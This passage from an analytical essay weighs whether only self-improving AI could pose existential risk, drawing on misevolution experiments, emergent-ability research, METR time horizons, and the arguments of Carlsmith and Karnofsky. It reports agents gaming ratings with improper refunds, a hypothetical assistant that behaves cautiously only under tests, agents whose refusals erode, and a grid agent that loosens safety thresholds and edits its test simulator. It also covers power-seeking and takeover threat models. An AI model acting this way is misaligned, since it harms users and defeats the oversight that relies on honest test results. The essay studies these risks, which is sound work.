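| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result is striking because the agent's weights never changed and its notes came from ordinary repair work. In about a quarter of cases after the change, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in actual harm. The comparison also doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the effect or whether any long passage about coding would have done the same. The new workflow, which generated three answers and selected one, also looked harmless, but it tended to select the most detailed answer, which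 could be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful.

Another memory experiment used 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some action had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models behaved unsafely. But the researchers had written the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the result shows how readily models follow such patterns but is little evidence of how often they would encounter one.

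Shao and colleagues also watched such a pattern develop over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, testing the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund after round 50, received a high rating, and learned from this to give refunds to get good ratings.

To study changes to the model itself, the researchers examined several systems that had trained on tasks they generated for themselves. All of the models that had produced their own training data became less safe. In two of them, tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, the decline was gradual. A computer-using agent that built its lessons around its recent failures lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. These systems trained themselves in a laboratory,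 so the results are a warning about products that might learn this way and do not describe any now in use.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence of misevolution. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents that created a tool for one job and reused it for a riskier one acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When offered popular software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code, even the best model turned down only 7.28%. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that model's figure to 69.0%. These results show that the agents were careless about code, but not that they had become more careless, because the experiments had no earlier state to compare them with.

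### Why a test made at release can expire

Governments and companies often test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. If the model doesn't change after that, the results still describe it until the next version. Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates what could happen if it does change, using an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its tests and is released. Security researchers then discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, usually for legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns that giving in satisfies them. It might even learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and become more cautious only then. After enough updates, the original test results no longer describe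 the model in use.

Testing CodeBot repeatedly would not fully solve the problem, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests and may simply get better at passing them. Barez hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still intact, but current methods rely on the model not changing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues add that if every user's copy learns separately, there will be far too many copies to test after each change. They propose that evaluators instead track how copies change over long series of simulated interactions, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a copy in real use will change.

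Simulating copies of a system might fail to predict its behaviour for two reasons. Small differences between copies could grow over time, as they do in weather forecasting. The system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of them safe, and could reach an unsafe one by a rare path even if every simulated copy ended up safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard both as open empirical questions. The refund agent in Shao's experiment gives some reason for concern, because the tests up to round 50 gave no sign of what happened later.

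How far the argument applies to present products depends on whether memory counts as a change to the model. Barez treats a test of a fixed-weight model as valid until the next update. That seems too generous for an agent that keeps notes, since Shao and colleagues found that notes alone cut one agent's refusals almost in half. Notes are still easier for evaluators to deal with than changing weights. Before release, they can load the model with the kind of notes it would gather over months of use and test it again, but they can't test weights that don't exist yet. If weights that change during use become common, they will also cause problems for laws that assume a finished product.

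### Resets and forgetting

The changes that commercial models now undergo in use are easy to undo, since a new session with an empty memory restores the version the developer tested. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its ability does not grow steadily as its notes accumulate. These are good reasons to doubt that session adaptation or memory alone could produce the runaway improvement Good described.

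A reset helps only if someone sees the need for one. The refund agent was getting high ratings, so a manager who judged it by customer satisfaction would have left it running. Owners also have a reason not to clear the memory of an agent that saves useful skills, because they would lose the useful entries along with the bad ones.

Catastrophic forgetting is a more basic technical obstacle to weight updates. Zweiger and colleagues gave their model a stream of passages, updated it after each one, and retested it on the earlier passages. Its performance on them declined as the updates accumulated, but never collapsed completely. Training the model to write good material was also slow, because judging a single attempt took 30 to 45 seconds. Until researchers solve forgetting, a model that keeps updating its weights will tend to lose some abilities as it gains others, so an explosion of ability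 by this route is unlikely.

Forgetting can also make a model less safe. Barez points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored, unprotected, in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a model that can forget old skills can forget that training too. Restoring it may be difficult. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models further safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

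## The argument for the restriction, premise by premise

Defenders of the restriction rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but their writings support a version with four premises:

1. An apocalyptic outcome requires abilities that defeat human countermeasures.
2. A model that cannot learn on its own has only the abilities that its training and instructions give it.
3. People can discover those abilities, and limit or withdraw the model, in time.
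4. Only self-optimization could carry a system past the point where people can do so.

If all four premises are true, no fixed-weight model can cause an apocalypse, and rules meant to prevent one can exempt such models. For the argument to cover today's chatbots, "learn on its own" must mean making lasting changes to the weights, because chatbots already learn within a session.

### Abilities that would defeat human countermeasures

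People would try to prevent their own extinction or a permanent loss of control, so AI could bring about either outcome only if their efforts failed. This premise is hard to dispute, except that people might also lose control gradually, without trying to keep it.

Milton Mueller doubts that any machine could acquire such abilities. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, and Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* reproduces the abstract. Mueller finds three fallacies behind the fear of extinction. The first is generality, the idea that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general; the second is anthropomorphism, which credits machines with goals, desires and a wish to preserve themselves; and the third is omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculation would bring unlimited physical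 power. He points out that an AI would need something like robots to act for it, and power and infrastructure to maintain itself, none of which a data centre can provide without human help.

Mueller is right that calculation alone does not act on the physical world. But an AI would not need unlimited power or generality to defeat the countermeasures people actually have. Its dependence on people is also a better safeguard against extinction than against loss of control. A dictator depends on the people who grow his food and guard his palace, yet he can rule them as long as enough of them have reasons to keep working for him.

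Mueller's example of misplaced anthropomorphism is a boat-racing video game in which an AI scored more points by going in circles than by winning the race. He blames a flaw in the game's reward structure rather than a will in the machine. That explanation is correct, but it also means a program can pursue something its makers did not want without having any desires.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this premise a more useful form in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describing AI as "normal technology". They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. In the route to disaster that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, growing capability first gives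 AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can interrupt the process at the first step by not letting capable systems acquire much power.

This argument does not depend on whether a system improves itself. If people can keep power away from a very capable system, they may be able to keep it away from a self-improving one too, and a system with fixed weights can hold power if people hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore offer a reason to worry less about AI in general, but not to think that only self-optimizing systems are dangerous.

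### Only the abilities that training and instructions give

The main evidence for this premise comes from a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If abilities can appear like this, a developer might build a larger model and find that it could also plan or deceive.

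Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), the study behind the Bath announcement. They suspected that the models were learning the tasks from the few solved examples that test prompts usually include, so they tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, with and without examples. They also compared base models, which have only learned to predict the next word, with instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow written requests.

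Without examples, the base models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests command of linguistic form. Instruction-tuned models solved a wider range of tasks without examples, but these were largely the tasks that base models could solve with examples, as Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) recount in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning lets a model do on request what it could otherwise do only by imitating examples, and that neither instruction tuning nor examples had produced a new ability to reason.

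Three of the researchers followed this up in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models, so that they knew which tasks each had practised, and compared tuned models with their base versions, which they gave solved examples. The two versions' scores rose and fell together across tasks, and the tuned models solved none of the tasks that the base models could not solve with examples. Replacing meaningful labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1" made both versions worse, which suggests that both relied on familiar patterns. The researchers inferred that the original training data limits what a model can do, and called existential concerns overstated. However, their models had at most 13 billion weights, and they could not inspect the original training data. Their result shows that instruction tuning did not raise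 the limit for these models, but not whether other kinds of training would.

#### From the experiments to "no existential threat"

Tayyar Madabushi explained the step to existential risk in the University of Bath's announcement. People had feared that larger models would unpredictably acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning. He argued that if the supposedly new abilities came from memory, command of language and in-context learning, a model would not "go away and do something completely unexpected". The announcement added that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. TU Darmstadt was more careful. The headline of its *LLMs* (2024) was that independent, complex thinking was "not (yet) possible", and Gurevych said only that the evidence did not support the emergence of the skills associated with specific threats.

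Even if the experiments were flawless, explaining an ability would not remove it. A model that can plan a break-in only after reading an example plan can still plan a break-in. The explanation also does not limit what future models could do. Lu and colleagues themselves attributed larger models' abilities to in-context learning, which they thought became more powerful with size until it was sufficient for a given task.

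The prediction about reasoning has failed. Soon after the study, companies released reasoning models, which they train to work through many intermediate steps by rewarding correct answers. Berti and colleagues report that one of these, OpenAI's o3, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, more than human experts. They conclude that such models cast doubt on the relevance of the 2024 findings. Much stronger models have appeared since.

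A narrower part of the study still holds. Models at the time did depend on examples or instruction tuning for most of the tasks, and making them larger had not by itself given them dependable reasoning. Companies got better reasoning largely by adding another kind of training. This fits the premise that a model has the abilities its training gives it, but it also makes that premise much less reassuring, because training proved able to produce the abilities that were missing in the study.

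#### The defenders' current view

Tayyar Madabushi and his new co-authors now call their account "context-directed extrapolation". On this view, a model extends patterns from its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, because the examples direct it to add an extra 1 to each sum. Bonial and colleagues count the patterns a model acquires in later rounds of training as part of the data it extends, so reasoning models don't automatically refute the account. They say their account would be incomplete if a model kept solving new problems even when the prompt ruled out the patterns it learned in training.

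This view supports the restriction better than the Bath announcement did. Anyone trying to take control from people who were fighting back would face situations without precedent, and a system that could only extend familiar patterns might fail in them. Bonial and colleagues cite research in which models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. They also cite a test of social understanding in which the best models scored 0.4 and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. But the models in that test were from the Flan-T5 family, which is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

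The evidence is mixed on whether models follow general procedures or retrieve examples. Berti and colleagues describe work by Yang and others, who found a three-stage mechanism in models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. Early layers replace the words in a pattern with abstract variables, middle layers work out the rule connecting these variables, and later layers turn the predicted variable back into a word. The researchers could tell which variable a model was using more than 98% of the time, even for words they had not used to build their detector. This looks more like a general procedure than a retrieved example. But Bonial and colleagues cite a study in which models got worse at completing random sequences when the words in them were rare in the training data. A general procedure that works best on familiar material could produce both findings.

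Bonial and colleagues also restrict their claim to models that only process text, excluding agents and models with tools because feedback and outside computation "can materially alter model capability". Agents are the systems most likely to act on the world, so the current version of the defence no longer covers the deployed systems that matter most to the restriction.

For a fixed-weight model, the premise is close to true by definition, because everything the model does must come from its weights, its input and the tools people connect to it. But this puts no upper limit on what it can do, just as a doctor who stopped learning the day she qualified would still know everything medical school had taught her.

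### Finding the abilities in time

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that people can find dangerous abilities before it is too late. Developers can audit a system before release and at intervals afterwards, monitor its behaviour, limit its access to what a task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Organisations also adopt technology gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) adds that the harm from a misdirected narrow system stays within one domain, even when it is severe.

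#### What a test can establish

If a model does something dangerous in a test, evaluators know that it can, but if it doesn't, they know only that it didn't under those conditions. In experiments that Lu and colleagues ran for another purpose, a base model that appeared to be guessing could solve the same task once the prompt contained a few examples. An evaluator who had left out the examples would have recorded the ability as absent. Asking a large model to reason step by step has had similar effects on mathematical word problems. Users may discover a better prompt months after a model's release, so the tests at release establish only a minimum for its abilities.

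Developers could reduce this uncertainty if they could predict a model's abilities before training it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities look sudden only because researchers give no credit for partly correct answers, and that improvement is smooth when they give partial credit. Berti and colleagues reply that partial credit can reward answers that are badly wrong. If the right answer to a sum is 9,724, a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

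Two later studies in their survey suggest how both sides could be partly right. Sun and Wang examined collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks, although gains became unpredictable beyond a certain size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some models succeeded at the task and others failed, with few in between, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A company can't afford to train a very large model hundreds of times, so it might know the odds fairly well and still be surprised by the result.

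Tests can also miss problems that only appear in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that seemed highly accurate during validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They also mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had evidently not anticipated. In both cases people discovered the problem after release and could correct it because the failures were limited. Most technologies become safer this way, but it would not work for a failure that people could not recover from.

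The paperclip example assumes that a system behaves the same way in small tasks as it will in large ones. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the system's behavior changes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect deception, advantages people don't have when judging whether a person is lying. Whether those methods will keep pace with the models is an open empirical question.

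#### What withdrawal requires

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it by switching it off. It has to notice the problem, accept the loss of revenue, and be sure nobody has taken a copy. Customers who have built the model into their work may object, but they can't keep it running.

Withdrawal is practically impossible once a company has published the weights. Anyone who downloaded them can run the model, and a court that banned it would have no list of who had a copy. Compression makes the problem worse because it lets people run a published model on much cheaper hardware than its developer used. Models store each weight as a number, and shorter numbers need less memory. Berti and colleagues report that LLaMA models kept most of their abilities when researchers cut each weight to 4 bits, although most collapsed at 2 bits. Another team combined several methods to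 shrink a model to about a tenth of its size with almost no loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor want defences where an attack would do its damage, rather than relying on withdrawal. Examples include email filters against phishing and checks on orders for materials that could be used in a biological weapon. These defences also work against attackers who use published models or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that making powerful AI widely available helps defenders and prevents a dangerous concentration of power. But they concede that spreading it through open models would risk releasing an out-of-control superintelligence, if such a thing were possible.

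Whether people can limit a model "in time" therefore depends partly on how quickly models gain new abilities. If models improve faster than hospitals, banks and laboratories can strengthen their defences, even an accurate warning from testing may come too late.

### Whether only self-optimization could go further

Many sceptics think that today's methods will fall well short of dangerous abilities unless AI starts improving itself. Brookings calls instructing generally capable models to improve themselves "the key step" to superintelligence. It cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey is a good reason to doubt that larger models alone will be enough. It is weaker evidence that AI must improve itself, because human researchers can also invent new approaches,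 as they have before.

#### El Louadi on the missing explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi checked the arguments of Good and Bostrom against the record of the previous three years. He found no system that had improved itself in a sustained and open-ended way. Experiments attempting this had made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers had devised every major advance in model design. Annual spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one.

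Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody can score more than 100% on MMLU, so yearly gains must shrink as models approach that score, however fast they are improving at other things. For most of the sixty years, no program could have contributed much to AI research, so those years were not a real test of Good's hypothesis. El Louadi also points to the smooth decline in prediction error as models grow, but such a decline can accompany a sudden gain in ability, as it did with three-digit addition. Similarly, researchers who retrained a Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian produced versions that predicted text almost equally well but differed by up to seven points on other tests.

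El Louadi is right in his central observation that companies have made progress by using enormous resources under human control. This counts against the premise that only self-optimization could take systems further, because it implies that models can become much more capable without improving themselves, as long as people keep paying for the next model.

#### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements show how much more capable AI models have become. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

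METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 60 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16, a more than 270-fold increase over GPT-4 in about three years. Each model's weights were fixed during use. The gains came from developers, who trained one model after another and kept the improvements.

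The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and the correction lowered those models' values by up to 20%. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because few of its present tasks are long enough. A success rate of 50% would be unacceptable in most jobs, but the trend does not depend on that threshold. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that horizons at the stricter level of 80% were doubling about every four months.

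A defender of the restriction could answer that these models increasingly helped to build one another, so the trend is a case of self-optimization. But if such weak recursion counts as self-optimization, the restriction no longer exempts the models that laboratories use internally. The answer also cannot explain the earlier part of the trend, when people did nearly all the work.

Forecasts about AI research have also held up poorly. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and inferred that there was plenty of time to make superintelligence safe. A little over a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and a technician's work had changed enough that "plenty of time" was a poor basis for policy.

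#### High scores and power over the world

Defenders reply to METR's figures, with good reason, that a high score does not make a model powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which is very little evidence of its ability to practise law. Tasks that are easy to score tend to differ from the most important parts of professional work, where the right answer depends on judgement and context. Reliability also takes much longer to achieve than an impressive demonstration. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of improvement, because every mistake on the road could kill someone. METR's tasks are easier to score than most real projects, so a 16-hour horizon does not show that a model could run a company for two days, let alone take over a country.

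Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit at both. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment. But it suggests that professional persuaders are further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

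The distinction between capability and power also offers less protection than it seems to, because people decide how much power a system gets, and higher capability tempts them to grant more. A company might give an agent its passwords, bank account and customer records because the agent is good at its job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution because unreliable systems lose money. They cite self-driving cars, where the companies with the best safety records have done best commercially. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, and they admit that a large enough company might do irreversible damage before it suffered commercially.

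Defenders can also point out that every retrained model is a new fixed-weight model, which its developer can test before release and hold back if it is too dangerous. This is correct, and it is the best reply to the argument from retraining. But defenders who make it give up the claim that only self-optimization could take a system past human control. Developers might train a model to that point themselves, and they would prevent a disaster by noticing in time, while they could still limit it.

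The argument therefore depends most on the third premise, that people can discover a model's abilities and act in time. If the premise is true, a fixed-weight model is safe however capable it is, while self-optimizing systems would still deserve special concern because their abilities can change after the tests. Fixed weights offer little protection if the premise is false. It is most plausible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, after thorough testing and with limited access to anything important, and least plausible for a highly capable model whose weights anyone can download.

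## Accidents at fixed ability, and harm that is neither accident nor malice

Even if people overlooked a dangerous ability in a fixed-weight model, an apocalypse might not follow. The model would need enough ability at release to cause one, because it would not gain more later. The ability required depends on the type of harm. A system could start a nuclear war by raising a false alarm, which takes almost no ability, but an agent would need a great deal to take power from people who resist. People might also lose control gradually, through AI systems that do what their owners ask.

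### A false alarm without a learning machine

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because ground radar showed nothing, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites' sensors had probably registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

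Nuclear forces on alert are tightly coupled, so a signal in one part can set off the next within minutes, leaving little time for anyone to step in. Financial markets and power grids can behave the same way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research on how a small trading error can trigger a chain of automated responses and how the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. In such a system, the harm depends on what the faulty part can set off. A warning program needs no intelligence to contribute to a nuclear war, because the destructive power is in the missiles.

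The Soviet system followed fixed rules, so the incident shows that a machine that cannot learn can bring nuclear war closer. War might not have followed if Petrov had reported an attack, because senior officers and political leaders could still have waited for radar to confirm the warning. The incident also doesn't show that AI would make such errors more common, since a program trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the reflection. But Petrov's best reason for doubt was his idea of what a sensible first strike would look like, which a program that only classified images would have lacked.

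Human checks are therefore the best objection to this route, and in 1983 they worked, but they protect people only while governments keep them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states which rely on people for defence may be at a disadvantage against states that hand more power to AI. A government could also keep an officer in the chain and still lose most of the protection. An officer who has a few minutes to decide, and whose system has been right a thousand times, might approve its warning as readily as Conitzer's judge would accept the label "high-risk".

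A nuclear war might also fall short of an apocalypse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in widely separated places and very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. It treats an irreversible collapse, in which some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation, as a separate outcome that needs its own argument. The events of 1983 are strong evidence that a catastrophe does not require self-optimization but much weaker evidence about extinction, so a defender of the restriction can accept them.

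### Carlsmith's six premises

An ordinary accident does not involve an opponent working to make it worse. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread. An agent that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it, so it is a better candidate for causing harm they could not recover from.

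*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems with three properties will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

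| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
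| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Recursive self-improvement is not among the premises, and he says he focuses on it less than some other writers do. His first premise requires a high level of ability but does not specify how a system reaches it, so a fixed-weight model that human researchers trained to that level would qualify.

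Such a model could also become dangerous after its release without becoming more capable. Carlsmith argues that whether a system seeks power depends on its objectives, its abilities and its circumstances. A misaligned agent with long-term goals might behave well for years because an attempt to gain power would probably fail. If other AI systems then disrupted society badly enough, the same attempt might become worthwhile, even though the agent's weights and abilities had not changed.

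*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument down slightly differently and includes the claim that some systems will be aware that they are AIs and of whether they are in training or in use. A model with that awareness could behave well only during tests, as CodeBot might, but it would not need to learn anything after its release to do so.

Current models may already have some of the abilities that Carlsmith requires. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI far better than professional canvassers at raising donations, and Carlsmith gives persuasion as an example of a task that brings power. It is less clear whether any model can plan over the months or years that seizing power might take, because METR's tasks are too short to measure this. A model also needs accurate information about its own situation. And a model that plans well in software might plan badly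 against a government.

#### The chance to correct course

People would probably respond while AI systems were causing a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith took this into account. One of his main reasons for doubting the fourth premise is that he expects a good number of warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people to the problem. He compares $1 trillion to the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and his 40% for the fifth premise reflects how far that much damage is from disempowering everyone.

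A warning helps only if people act on it. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 gave companies real warnings, but incentives can discourage them from acting. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, a careful company will fall behind a reckless competitor unless governments or the companies themselves coordinate. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination and expected some failures to go undetected after release. These problems make correction harder, but he still thought it more likely than not that people would avoid complete disempowerment even after damage on that scale.

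#### How much the numbers can bear

Carlsmith describes his estimate as unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, although he then thought 4% was closer. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the report, thought Carlsmith's 5% was too low. It implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter considered far too high.

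Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make the total too low, because people are reluctant to give any single premise a probability close to 100%. To check for this, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had already settled on the longer version, which he admits limits the value of the check. The total may also be too low because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises were false.

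The numbers are too uncertain to decide how much a government should spend on the risk. They matter less for the necessity thesis, which says that the risk from systems that do not optimize themselves is zero or negligible. To defend that thesis against Carlsmith, someone would have to show that one of his premises holds only if the system improves itself. The first premise is the obvious one to try, because people might never manage to build the systems it describes on their own.

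### Strength in numbers

Carlsmith's systems outperform the best humans at certain tasks. But Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI with ordinary human skills could overpower humanity if there were enough of it. He thought that a hostile AI population with humanlike skills, about as large as the human population or larger, would be a "civilization-level problem". He meant a literal defeat, in which AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, rather than one in which it subtly manipulated people or left them less informed.

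The argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy needs about 3 × 10²¹ calculations a year. The computing used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky also expected hundreds of millions of copies. None of them would have to be smarter than a capable person or to improve.

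*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives a more recent estimate. Amodei writes that a company could use the computing resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Each copy could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, two million copies would do as much thinking in a day as 100 million people, if the work could be divided among them.

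Much work can't be sped up by adding more copies. Adding programmers to a late project often slows it down, and a chemical reaction takes the same time however many copies are running. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system. The copies would also share the same weaknesses, so a method that stopped one might stop them all. Unless they had common goals and a way to coordinate undetected, they would be no more able to act as an army than 300 million office workers are.

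The copies' need for physical means is a more serious objection. As Mueller argued, a data centre cannot supply its own electricity or repair its own hardware, and its owner can cut the power. Copies that controlled money could pay people to do physical work, and people who sympathised with them or profited from them might do it willingly. The copies could also use machines already under computer control. But each of these steps would give people another chance to notice, and the AI would have to keep its supplies secure until it no longer depended on human help. On Karnofsky's argument, each copy would need much less ability, but the copies would still need extensive access to the outside world.

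Companies decide how many copies of a model run and what those copies can access, so harm by this route is possible even if no model ever improves itself. "Fixed ability" is also ambiguous, because a hundred million copies of a model may be harmful even if one copy is harmless, and no test of a single copy would reveal the difference.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

Carlsmith estimated that people would struggle to give capable systems safe objectives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves that under certain conditions almost any fixed objective leads to disaster if the system pursuing it is capable enough. The proof concerns objectives that score only outcomes, such as an instruction to cure a disease by any method, which the paper calls consequentialist. The term excludes objectives that score the actions themselves, for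 instance by how closely they resemble what a person would do.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score rises, and so does the danger of a catastrophic blackout. The grid's owner could forbid these tricks after noticing them, but could not forbid all the others in advance.

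An agent with no skill would do little harm in the same job, because it could hardly produce a change that anyone would accept. Marklund and colleagues make the same comparison with robots. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition, because people are unlikely to be able to live in the arrangement that scores highest. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two levels of performance. Their definition is much broader than "apocalyptic outcome", since it covers a large blackout as well as the end of the world.

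#### What the proof assumes and concludes

The theorem has several conditions:

- The designer sets the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment well enough to choose whatever course of action scores highest.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.
- What the agent is able to bring about is unrelated to what the designer wants.

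If the agent is to avoid catastrophe under these conditions, the objective must contain at least

*I* ≥ *D* / *p*

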